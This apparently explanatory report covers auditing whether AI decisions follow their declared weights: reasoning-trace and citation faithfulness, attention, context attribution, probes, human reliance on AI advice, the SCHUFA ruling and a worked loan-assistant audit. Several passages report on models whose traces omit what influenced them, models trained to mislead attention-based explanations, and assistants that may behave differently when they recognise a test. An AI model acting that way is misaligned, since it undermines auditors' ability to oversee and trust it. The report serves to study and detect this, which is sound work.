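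Even a trace that mentioned every influence would not show how much weight each one had. Suppose a professor's hint raises the probability of option B from 20% to 60% in one model and from 20% to 95% in another. Both traces may say that the professor favours B, even though the log-odds shift is 1.8 in the first model and 4.3 in the second. The hint tests also leave out any influence too small to change the answer.

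A trace can also describe a different route to the answer from the one the model took. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases where the trace contained a mistake in an intermediate step and the model reached the right answer without correcting that mistake in writing. To check whether an answer depends on the written steps, researchers cut the trace short or insert errors into it. Young cites tests of this kind by Lanham and colleagues, who found that how much Claude models' answers depended on the trace varied considerably between tasks. Even if the answer depends on the trace, the trace may be incomplete, because a hint can shape the written argument without appearing in it.

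Some evidence also favours traces. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the task. A trace is therefore probably a better guide to a long calculation than to a choice between two suppliers, which a model may be able to make without writing anything down.

### Citations that support and citations that influenced

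A cited document can support a statement without having influenced it. For example, a model may know from training that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, write that down, and then cite any retrieved page that supports it. A reader can check that support by opening the page. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the document influenced the statement, meaning that the model would have been less likely to write the same thing without the document.

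Many citations don't even support the sentence they are attached to. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, collected answers from ten search-based models to 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums. They downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each page backed up the sentence that cited it. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% misrepresented their source or had no basis in it, with rates for individual models between 12.3% and 44.9%. The downloaded text may differ from what a model saw when it searched, which could account for some of the failures. The study did not test whether the cited pages influenced the answers, so it doesn't show how many of the accurate citations named a document the model had used.

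Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a model's citation changes when its answer stays the same. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered questions from five retrieved passages and ended each sentence with one citation. The researchers then copied four consecutive words from one of those sentences to the end of a passage that sentence had not cited, and repeated the request. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

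The citation followed the planted words in 9% to 15% of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 3% on a set based on other web pages. Other researchers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of about 7 percentage points.

One variant of the test shows why a control is necessary. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then checked whether the new answer cited that passage anywhere. It did in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words the figure was 100%, because they had chosen passages that the answer already cited, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

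Four words could redirect 9% to 15% of citations, but this figure does not measure how many ordinary citations name a passage that had no influence. That share could be higher or lower. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the doctored passage does contain words from the answer, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. An auditor can test influence more directly by deleting the cited passage and measuring how much less likely the model becomes to make the same statement.

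### Attention

Citations are text that a model writes about its answer, whereas attention is part of the computation that produces the answer. At each step, a network with attention gives every word it can draw on a score, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and uses those numbers to average the words' internal representations:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

Each v is a list of numbers representing one word, and each a is that word's attention weight. Attention weights differ from both decision weights and a network's parameters because the network computes new ones for every input. Researchers can display them as a heat map over the text, which can lead people to assume that they show which words mattered.

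Two papers in 2019 disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied small networks that classified text or answered questions about it. They compared each word's attention weight with other measures of its importance, such as how much the output changed when they left the word out, and found mostly weak correlations. They also replaced the attention weights with very different ones and often got nearly the same prediction. They argued that if two different sets of weights go with the same prediction, neither can be *the* explanation for it.

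In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each case while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, whereas a real network has to compute its own attention weights. When they trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention, alternatives were harder to find. They also found tasks on which fixed, equal attention worked about as well as learned attention, so heat maps could explain little on those tasks. In their view, whether attention counts as explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible account of a prediction or the only correct one.

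Later work supported caution about treating attention weights as a measure of influence. An attention weight multiplies a word's representation, so a large weight on a small representation adds little. For example, a full stop with a weight of 0.7 and a representation of length 0.1 contributes 0.07. The word "bankrupt", with a weight of 0.2 and a length of 2, contributes 0.4. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues found that punctuation and separator marks in BERT, an early language model, had large weights but small representations. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2020), Pruthi and colleagues trained models that gave certain words very little attention but still relied on them.

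Attention is even harder to interpret in modern LLMs, which compute many sets of attention weights in every layer. After the first few layers, the representation at one word's position also contains information from other words, so attention to the position of "bankrupt" may carry information about the company's name. An auditor can use attention to decide which inputs to test first, but still needs to run the tests.

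### Scoring passages by removing them

Removing a passage and observing the decision does measure influence. As the second section explained, though, deleting passages one at a time can miss information that two of them share. A method known as context attribution, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe in *ContextCite* (2024), removes random subsets instead. The auditor keeps or drops each passage at random, records the log-odds of the original output, repeats this many times and fits a linear model:

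log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ.

Each x is 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it is not, and each b is that passage's score. Take a loan file with three passages: an employer's letter, a bank statement and a credit report. The letter and the statement both give the applicant's income. With only three passages, the auditor can try all eight subsets (the figures are invented):

| Passages kept | Log-odds of approval |
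|---|---|
| None | −1 |
| Letter | 1 |
| Statement | 1 |
| Credit report | 0 |
| Letter and statement | 1 |
| Letter and credit report | 2 |
| Statement and credit report | 2 |
| All three | 2 |

The log-odds average 1.5 in the four rows with the letter and 0.5 in the four rows without it, so the letter's score is 1. The statement and the credit report also score 1. If the auditor had only deleted one passage at a time from the full file, the letter and the statement would both have scored 0.

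The linear model predicts log-odds of 2.5 for the full file, when the true value is 2, because it adds the effects of the letter and the statement as if they contained separate information. The letter's score of 1 is an average over files with and without the statement, but removing only the letter from the actual file would change nothing. The scores are therefore more useful if the auditor also reports the effects of single deletions and checks how well the linear model predicts subsets not used to fit it.

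Twenty passages have more than a million subsets, so the auditor has to sample them, which makes small scores uncertain. For a long answer, the method usually measures how likely the model is to repeat its original wording. A passage can then score high because it affected the phrasing, even if the conclusion would have been the same without it. An auditor who cares about the decision should measure the log-odds of the decision instead.

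An input can also get a low attribution score even though the decision depends on it. A low score is therefore a reason to test the input directly, by changing it and counting how often the decision changes, before concluding that it has no weight.

### Information that a model holds but may not use

A probe is a classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity. If a probe can tell a loan applicant's age from a model's activity just before the model decides, the model must have kept some information about age, but the decision may not depend on it. The model may have kept the age to mention in a summary, or may have picked it up while reading the file and never used it again.

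A researcher has to intervene to find out whether the model uses the information, because the question is causal. They can run the model on two files that differ only in the applicant's age, copy the relevant activity from one run into the other, and see whether the decision changes. Another method is steering. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues used it to change how often a model abstained, and Li, Wu and colleagues used it to set a belief without the coin tosses that would normally produce it.

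Interventions can also mislead. The copied or added pattern may contain more than the researcher intended, and a strong intervention can put the network into a state that never arises in normal use. If an intervention has no effect, the model may still hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) tested how much an observer gains from reading internal activity without intervening. They first collected examples of unexpected behaviour and edited prompts to measure what caused it. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the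 behaviour.

In some conditions, Opus could also use one of three tools that turn internal activity into text. One answers questions about the activity, one describes it in prose, and one lists its features. None improved the predictions for either model studied, even when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions instead. The tools' output almost always described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour. But among edits that did change the behaviour, the prose descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

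The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find behaviour that others had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a trained-in concept appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out in the model's internal activity, whereas an ordinary influence comes from something in the prompt, so its presence in the activity is unsurprising. Their experiment excluded interventions, which would have come close to running the edit itself. The experiment also doesn't show how well any tool could have done, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit.

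Auditors can afford to measure an influence directly when they can change it in the prompt. Each of these investigations involved 5 to 15 experiments and cost about $1 to $2. Internal methods would be more valuable for questions that an auditor can't settle with a clean edit to the prompt, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test, but nobody can check the tools' results in those cases.

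Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The training worked, but the models had no apparent advantage in predicting themselves. After Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were trained on the same data, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

### Whether reports and decisions share a computation

Atkinson and colleagues call a self-report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and they looked for signs of grounding inside Qwen3-32B. They started from the two versions of the model described in the section on declared weights. The early version chose by its assigned weights but reported them poorly, while the later one followed and reported them well.

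They trained a small add-on for one new fictional character on top of each version, using the same data for both, and kept 32 such pairs. All 64 models chose in line with their character's weights. The correlation between reported weights and the weights behind the choices was above .9 in models built on the later version and below .3 in those built on the early version.

The researchers then estimated how much each of the add-on's components contributed to choosing and to reporting. They gradually turned the add-on up from zero and traced the change in the output back to the add-on's components. They compared each model's two lists of scores using a measure that is 1 when the lists have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the difference. In both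 groups, reporting relied most on layer 38 of the network's 64. Choosing also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but it relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

These scores only approximate causal effects, so Atkinson and colleagues then ran an intervention. They switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the add-on's effect on the *other* task returned. Inaccurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times as many components as accurate ones to recover the same share. This is stronger evidence that the accurate reporters used the same components for both tasks.

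Another experiment suggests that where a network stores its preferences affects how accurately it can report them. Qwen3-14B did not learn to accurately report the weights it gives to inputs when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. One explanation is that the parts of the network that produce reports can only use preferences stored in earlier layers.

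The method is not yet reliable enough to certify an individual model's reports. Similarity varied widely among the accurate reporters (mean 0.34, standard deviation 0.26), and the two groups overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues therefore warn that low similarity is not strong evidence that a report is inaccurate. A model may also report correctly through a separate mechanism, which would make its report accurate but ungrounded. All the accurate reporters were built on a version trained for longer, which may explain some of the difference between the groups. The preferences were also simple weighted sums of five attributes, and nobody knows whether the result extends to decisions without a known formula.

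### Present limits

The leading interpretability teams, which study the internal workings of models, have scaled back their aim of explaining whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn from reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Anthropic's team also now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months over its earlier programme of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

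Written reasoning may become less informative in newer models. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic also describes an internal workspace in Claude that holds content which never appears in its output. An auditor who relies on traces could miss more of what influences newer models' decisions, even if those models disclose hints in tests at the same rate as older ones.

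An alternative is to use tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

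## How much the final decision draws on a score when people or rules act on it

Evidence from inside a model can at best show how the model reached its output, which is often only one input to a larger decision. A bank may compare a model's score with a fixed limit, or a doctor may read a suggested diagnosis before choosing a treatment. The output's weight in the decision then depends on the rule or person that acts on it.

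### Cut-offs

Suppose a model estimates each loan applicant's chance of repaying, and the bank's software approves everyone who scores at least 0.80. Applicants at 0.81 and 0.99 get the same result, while applicants at 0.79 and 0.81 get opposite results. In log-odds, the difference between 0.81 and 0.99 is 3.15, about 25 times the difference of 0.13 between 0.79 and 0.81, but only the smaller difference changes the decision.

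A yes-or-no decision has to change somewhere, and the bank's payoffs may well imply a threshold of 0.80, so this isn't an error in itself. But it makes the score's weight hard to summarise. Lowering the score of the applicant at 0.99 by 0.05 doesn't change the decision, whereas lowering it to 0.50 results in a refusal. An auditor who tried only small changes would conclude that the score had no weight for this applicant.

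The average effect of a small change in score depends on how many applicants are near the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.80 and 4% of applicants score between 0.78 and 0.80, adding 0.02 to every score changes 4% of the decisions. If the bank moves the cut-off to a range where few applicants score, the same addition changes fewer decisions, even though the model is the same. Random variation between runs also matters most near the cut-off. If an LLM scores the same file 0.78 on one run and 0.82 on the next, the bank would refuse the applicant on the first run and approve them on the second. If the model tends to produce round numbers, many applicants may score exactly 0.80, and the choice between "at least 0.80" and "above 0.80" could affect more people than a change to the model.

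### Scores that are only advisory

A score can determine who gets a loan even if the bank calls it advisory because a loan officer signs every decision. If officers have time to read only the 50 highest-scoring files out of 200, the other 150 applicants fall below a cut-off that nobody set deliberately.

To measure the score's weight, the auditor can give officers copies of past or invented files that differ only in the score. If they approve 90% of files marked 0.85 and 30% of the same files marked 0.75, the higher score raises the log-odds of approval by about 3.0. If the approval rates are 90% and 88%, the score has little weight over that range, no matter how often officers agree with it.

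### What people say about an assistant and whether they follow it

An auditor might also ask the officers how much they trust the score, but people's stated trust can differ from their actual reliance, as it does in models. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that in the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. Students saw the correct answer after each of these conversations.

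On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the student. The researchers had picked a question the student was unsure about, so some students would have switched answers anyway, a share the researchers estimated at 40% from the students' initial confidence. After the last conversation, students rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation, and the researchers treated this as a rating of the assistant's reliability.

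| Assistant's record | Reliability rating (out of 7) | Students who adopted its final answer | Log-odds shift compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% | 3.53 |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% | 1.81 |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% | 0.93 |

Students who had seen the assistant fail four times rated it 2.5 out of 7 and still adopted its answer 61% of the time. The estimated effect of the advice is the 21 points above chance, and a rating of 2.5 doesn't imply any particular rate of following it. The ratings and the shifts are in the same order across the three groups, so comparing their order shows no mismatch.

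A stronger argument that these students relied on the assistant too much is that they rated the frequency of its errors at 5.6 out of 7. If they meant that it was wrong more often than right on these two-option questions, they should have shifted away from the answers it endorsed, not toward them. But the assistant also gave arguments, and a student could distrust it in general and still find a particular argument convincing. The comparison is also weakened because students gave the ratings after learning the correct answer to the fifth question. A student it had just misled could have rated it worse because of an error they didn't know about when they followed it.

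To separate the effect of arguments from that of a bare recommendation, a later experiment with 420 students had some talk with the assistant and showed others only a line stating its answer. This time the final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant recommended the wrong answer. Among students who received feedback, an always-wrong assistant changed 21% of answers through conversation and 6% through the single line, neither reliably above the 3% expected by chance. People can therefore learn to discount a bad adviser, at least on questions where they are already confident.

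Without feedback, students did not learn to rely less on a wrong assistant. In a second experiment, where they never saw the correct answers, they adopted the final answer of an always-wrong assistant 89% of the time and that of an always-right one 90% of the time. They rated the always-wrong assistant as having made more errors (4.0 out of 7, against 3.0 for the always-right one), but their reliability ratings for the two (3.9 and 4.5) did not differ significantly. The students may have noticed some errors without acting on them.

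Jones and colleagues found that people's ratings of an adviser mostly tracked how much they relied on it, especially when they received feedback. Their fourth experiment, which also gave feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. People followed GPT-5 more often and rated it as more reliable. When GPT-5 had a perfect record rather than a mixed one, the share who adopted its final answer rose from 55% to 90%, and its reliability rating improved. For human advisers, the share rose only from 45% to 51%, which could be chance, and the rating did not reliably improve. Where ratings and behaviour differed, the ratings usually reflected the adviser's quality better, so a survey could make users look more careful than they are.

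The participants earned nothing for accuracy, and the advisers argued for answers they had been assigned, so these percentages may not apply to a loan officer using an ordinary assistant.

### Displayed confidence

Many systems show a confidence level beside each recommendation so that users know when to rely on it. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how these confidence levels affect people's decisions. They had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles, see advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and answer again. The "AI" giving the advice was a script that gave the right answer to half of the puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone got about 26% right.

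The researchers called a label calibrated if it was high on right advice or low on wrong advice, and miscalibrated if the reverse was true. This is stricter than the usual meaning, which applies to the average over many answers rather than to each one. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated labels (0 to 4).

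Fregosi and colleagues found that miscalibrated confidence labels were associated with two errors, abandoning a right answer for wrong advice and rejecting right advice. They measured the first with an index that compares the odds of abandoning the right answer with the odds of keeping it. The index was 0.46 when the wrong advice carried high confidence and 0.14 when it carried low confidence. A similar index for rejecting right advice was 6.29 with miscalibrated labels and 0.54 with calibrated ones. A confidence label can therefore influence a decision even if the system that produced it doesn't use it.

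Each puzzle came with the same advice and the same label every time, so differences between puzzles could explain part of these effects. Showing the same advice on the same puzzle with different labels would measure the label's weight more cleanly.

People rated the advice as almost equally useful whether the labels were calibrated (2.21 out of 4) or not (2.09), despite the large difference in accuracy. The confidence level affected ratings more, with averages of 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice. An operator who chose a display by asking users how useful they found it could therefore end up with one that reports high confidence without being well calibrated.

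### Asking for advice and using it

A person's trust in a system can affect whether they consult it, how much of its output they use, or both. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured the two separately. In early 2024, they asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events, such as a camping trip. Before planning each one, participants rated their confidence in themselves and in generative AI. They could then request a plan that GPT-4 had written in advance and use as much of it as they liked.

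Participants requested advice for 81% of the events. An increase of one standard deviation in their confidence in the AI was associated with a rise of 1.64 in the log-odds of requesting advice, which multiplies the odds by about five. The same increase in self-confidence was associated with a fall of 1.68 in the log-odds.

Once people had the advice, their confidence hardly predicted how much of it they used. The researchers measured use by the similarity between the advice and the finished plan, on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI was associated with a 0.02 increase in similarity, and the same increase in self-confidence with a 0.03 decrease. One reason may be that people with little confidence in the AI had often not asked for advice, so confidence varied less among those who did. Over half of the plans written after a request were more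 than 80% similar to the advice.

To test whether the advice caused this similarity, Colombatto and colleagues ran a second study, in which they randomly chose which of 300 people would see advice. Of the plans written with the advice, 25% were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 1% of those written without it.

The researchers had also removed some important steps from the advice. People who saw the advice included 17.9% of the removed steps in their plans, while people who worked alone included 24.7%. Yet plans written with advice were more complete overall, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 43.5% for plans written without it. An audit of only the suggestions people copied would miss the effect of these omissions.

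Seeing the advice also raised people's confidence in the AI. A trust rating collected after a decision may therefore partly reflect the decision, so an auditor who wants to know whether trust predicts reliance should collect the rating before the decision.

### The legal question in the SCHUFA case

European courts have had to decide how much a lender must rely on a score before the score itself counts as a decision. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely a person is to meet payment commitments and sends that probability to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. The company told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

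Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In case C-634/21, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held on 7 December 2023 that calculating a person's score is itself such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with that person. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), describes the condition as clients giving the score "a determining role" in granting credit. Such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards.

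The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the extra information that the regulation requires about automated decisions, and the bank generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Calling a score preparation for someone else's decision therefore does not take it outside Article 22 if that decision draws strongly on it.

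The judgment sets no percentage for "strongly". The CJEU relied on a finding by the referring court, the administrative court in Wiesbaden, that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". This is an incomplete measure of the score's weight in the decision because it leaves out how often banks would have refused the same applicants if they had better scores. Suppose a bank refuses 97% of applicants with low scores. If it would have refused 90% of them anyway because of their income, the low score raises the log-odds of refusal by 1.3. If it would otherwise have refused only 20%, the low score raises them by 4.9.

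The CJEU also did not presume that SCHUFA scores generally determine banks' decisions. National courts have to assess that case by case, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* explains. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the question on 21 October 2026, when it overturned the judgments in four cases. A court in Dresden must hear them again, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). Nicolas's *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026) reports that a person's right to more detail about how the score was calculated depends on whether the score was decisive in a company's contract decision.

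Applicants have difficulty proving how much a score counted, because they see a single refusal and cannot resubmit the same file with a different score. The lender holds most of the evidence. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the federal judges named six appeal courts that had set the standard of proof too high for consumers. SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model at issue, but Hubrig (2026) warns in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* against dismissing the rulings as outdated, because they will also shape future scores.

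## Planning, running and reporting an audit of weighting

A lender can do something that an applicant can't, which is to submit the same file again with one document changed. Anyone who operates an AI system has this advantage and can combine the tests from earlier sections into one audit:

1. List every score the system shows or logs.
2. Write down the decision weight that each score implies.
3. Choose the cases.
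4. Decide how large a difference is acceptable and how many cases it takes to detect a larger one.
5. Run the tests, including controls.
6. Find the cause of each mismatch.
7. Correct it and test again on new cases.

The loan assistant in this section and all its figures are invented. It reads an applicant's bank statements, credit file and employer's reference letter, then approves or refuses the loan. In its documentation, the bank declares weights of 50 for the bank statements, 40 for the credit file and 10 for the letter.

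### Listing the scores and what they imply

The assistant also shows loan officers how confident it is in each recommendation. A separate fraud-checking model gives every letter an authenticity score from 0 to 100, which goes into a log. For each score, the auditor writes down how the system should behave if it acts on that score:

| Score | Where it appears | What it implies | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
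| Declared weights of 50, 40 and 10 | Documentation | Improving each document from unfavourable to favourable shifts the log-odds of approval in the ratio 50:40:10 | Regression on randomised files |
| Confidence in the recommendation | Loan officer's screen | Under bank policy, the assistant refers a file to an officer if its confidence is below 70% | Comparison of confidence with referrals |
| Authenticity score of the letter | Log | A favourable letter helps less if its score is low | Changing the score and resending the file |

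The auditor should agree on these rules with the bank before running any tests. A declared weight of 50 could also mean that bank statements decide half of all cases, or just that they matter most, and a bank that dislikes the result could switch to whichever meaning matches the result. If nobody can say what behaviour would contradict a score, the auditor should record the score as untestable.

The authenticity score comes from a separate component, so the auditor also checks whether it reaches the component that makes the decision. The auditor searches the text sent to the assistant and finds no authenticity scores, because the software only logs them.

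An auditor who looked only at the decisions could have missed that the score has no effect. Refusals might still be more common when letters have low scores, because the fraud-checking model and the assistant could both react to the same spelling mistakes. Changing a score from 95 to 5 without changing the letter would separate the two explanations. In another system, the software might delete letters that score below 20 before the assistant reads the file, so the auditor should look for every place where the software uses the score and test values on both sides of any cut-off.

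### Setting the tolerance

The bank accepts a difference of up to 8 points on each declared weight, a limit it chose based on the effect on applicants. In a small trial, the three documents together could shift the log-odds of approval by about 3, so one point of weight was worth about 0.03. Eight points are worth 0.24, enough to raise an applicant's chance of approval from 50% to 56%. A bank that considers this effect too large should choose a smaller limit and test more cases.

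The auditor will estimate each weight with a 95% confidence interval and reach one of three verdicts:

- **Mismatch:** the whole interval is outside the tolerance.
- **Agreement:** the whole interval is inside the tolerance.
- **Unresolved:** the interval is partly inside and partly outside.

Finding no significant difference between the measured and declared weights is not enough to establish agreement, because a very small test has such a wide interval that almost any system would pass. The bank also has to set the tolerance before the auditor runs the test, since afterwards it could choose one that the assistant already meets.

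### Choosing the cases

The auditor needs to vary the three documents independently to separate their effects. But this can produce files that no real applicant would submit, and a system may treat those files differently from real ones.

Huang and Hooker describe how rare combinations of inputs can hide discrimination in insurance pricing. Insurers often check their models with partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one characteristic, such as the driver's age. To draw the plot, software enters the same age in every customer's record, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other ages. Some of these records combine a young driver with decades of driving experience. In the research Huang and Hooker describe, changing how a model treated such combinations made its plot look neutral on age, while its predictions for real customers stayed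 almost the same.

They recommend examining outputs for real groups of customers instead. This avoids impossible records, but real borrowers with good credit files often have healthy bank statements too. Comparing groups may therefore not show which of the two the system relied on. To address this, the loan auditor uses two sets of cases. The main set contains 2,000 files assembled from anonymised real documents, with each document chosen at random to be favourable or unfavourable. The auditor edits names, dates and salaries so that the documents in each file agree. The second set contains real past files in which the auditor changes only the letter. If the letter's effect differs much between the two sets, the main result may not apply to real applicants.

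The second set also helps with systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. An assistant might apply its declared weights more carefully to a file that looks like an exercise than to an ordinary one. Placeholder names, repeated templates and hundreds of near-identical requests from one account could all reveal a test. The auditor should send test files by the same route and in the same format as real ones, but to a copy of the system where they can't affect anyone's loan. If a reasoning trace mentions a test, the system may have recognised one. If the trace doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that the system didn't recognise it, because traces leave out many influences.

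### Results for the loan assistant

The regression gives coefficients of 1.2 for the bank statements, 0.9 for the credit file and 0.9 for the letter. They add up to 3.0, so dividing each by 3.0 gives shares of 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Document | Declared weight | Acceptable range | Measured weight | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statements | 50 | 42–58 | 40 | 35–45 | Unresolved |
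| Credit file | 40 | 32–48 | 30 | 25–35 | Unresolved |
| Reference letter | 10 | 2–18 | 30 | 25–35 | Mismatch |

The letter has three times the weight the bank declared, and even the lower end of its interval is 7 points above the acceptable range. The 20-point excess adds 0.6 to the log-odds of approval, which would raise an applicant's chance from 50% to about 65%.

The other two weights are probably too low, but their intervals overlap the acceptable ranges. If the estimates stayed at 40 and 30, it would take about 12,000 files to establish whether the weights fall outside those ranges. That would be a poor use of money, because the three shares add up to 100 and correcting the letter's weight will change the others.

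The auditor can check the result without relying on the regression's formula by sending the system a few hundred pairs of applications with similar bank statements. In each pair, one applicant has a good credit file and a poor letter, and the other has the reverse. The first applicant should have a clearly better chance of approval if the declared weights are right, and the same chance as the second if the measured weights are right.

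### How many cases a test needs

The auditor also removes the letter from 400 files, and the decision reverses in 40 of them, or 10%. The margin of error for a proportion like this is roughly

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/400) = 0.029,

or about 3 percentage points either way. The true reversal rate is therefore likely to be between 7% and 13%. Halving the margin would take four times as many files. If none of the 400 decisions had reversed, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%.

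When the auditor sends another 400 files twice without changing them, 2% of the decisions reverse by chance. Removing the letter therefore accounts for about 8 of the 10 percentage points, with a margin of about 3. The reversal rate is close to the letter's declared weight of 10 only by coincidence. It depends on how many applicants are near the borderline, so it can't confirm a declared weight.

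Estimating shares takes more cases than estimating a reversal rate, because each share depends on three uncertain coefficients. With 400 files, the letter's measured weight of 30 would have had a margin of about 11 points instead of 5. If the true weight were 30, an audit of 400 files would find a mismatch only slightly more than half the time, while an audit of 2,000 would find one almost every time. These figures assume that each document is favourable in half the files and that the assistant approves about half of them.

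Repeated runs of one file are not separate cases. If an auditor runs 40 files ten times each, and each file either always reverses or never does, the margin of error is about 9 points, rather than the 3 it would be if the 400 runs were counted as separate cases. *TradeoffBench*, the test of judges with conflicting criteria, similarly drew 4,200 pairs of responses from 700 tasks. To calculate intervals, Pan and colleagues repeatedly sampled whole tasks at random rather than single pairs. For GLM-4-9B, which wrongly picked a winner in 81% of conflicts, the interval was 79% to 83%.

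An audit with many scores will also produce some errors by chance. On average, one in twenty 95% intervals will miss the true value. The auditor can use wider intervals or repeat any failed test on new files before reporting a mismatch.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | What an auditor can check | What may remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether decisions follow declared weights, trust ratings and reported confidence when inputs change | Whether software adds or removes inputs on the way |
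| Logs and token probabilities | Which documents and scores reached the model, which version ran, and shifts too small to reverse a decision | Whether the model used an input that it received, until the auditor changes that input |
| Internal activity | Whether changing something the model represents, such as a suspicion that it is in a test, changes the decision | Whether the intervention changed anything else |

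Every step of the loan audit so far needed only outputs, except the search for the authenticity score, which needed the logs. Without logs, an outsider could have seen that letters with low scores were not treated differently, but could not have told whether the score was missing or the assistant had ignored it.

Token probabilities can reduce the number of runs an audit needs, although a model that reasons in text must still be run several times. Internal access is most useful when editing the file cannot answer the question. For example, an auditor who suspects that the assistant recognises tests could try to suppress that recognition through steering and check whether the assistant then gives the letter a different weight.

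### Finding the cause and correcting it

The audit of the loan assistant turns up four problems, each with a different cause.

| Cause | Finding that points to it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong score | The decision follows the score, but the score is inaccurate | Recalibrate or replace the score |
| Ignored score | Changing the score does not change the decision | Connect the score to the decision, or stop displaying it |
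| Wrong combination | The system still departs from the declared weights when it gets correct scores for every factor | Calculate the total in ordinary software |
| Hidden input | The decision changes when the declared factors stay the same and something else changes | Remove the input, or declare it and justify its use |

The assistant's confidence score is wrong, because experienced officers who review the recommendations it made with 90% confidence agree with only 75% of them. The bank needs to recalibrate the score using reviewed cases. Making the assistant follow the score more closely would not help, since it already refers files below 70% to an officer, as bank policy requires.

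The authenticity score has no effect because the software never passes it to the assistant. Adding the score to the assistant's prompt might not be enough, since models can give a reliability figure too little weight. A rule in the software that sends letters with low scores to an officer would be easier to verify.

The letter's excess weight could come from how the assistant reads letters or from how it combines the documents. To find out which, the auditor replaces the documents with short ratings, such as "bank statements favourable, credit file unfavourable, letter favourable". The letter's share falls only from 30 to 28. The assistant still overweights the letter when it has no letter to read, so the excess comes mainly from how it combines the documents.

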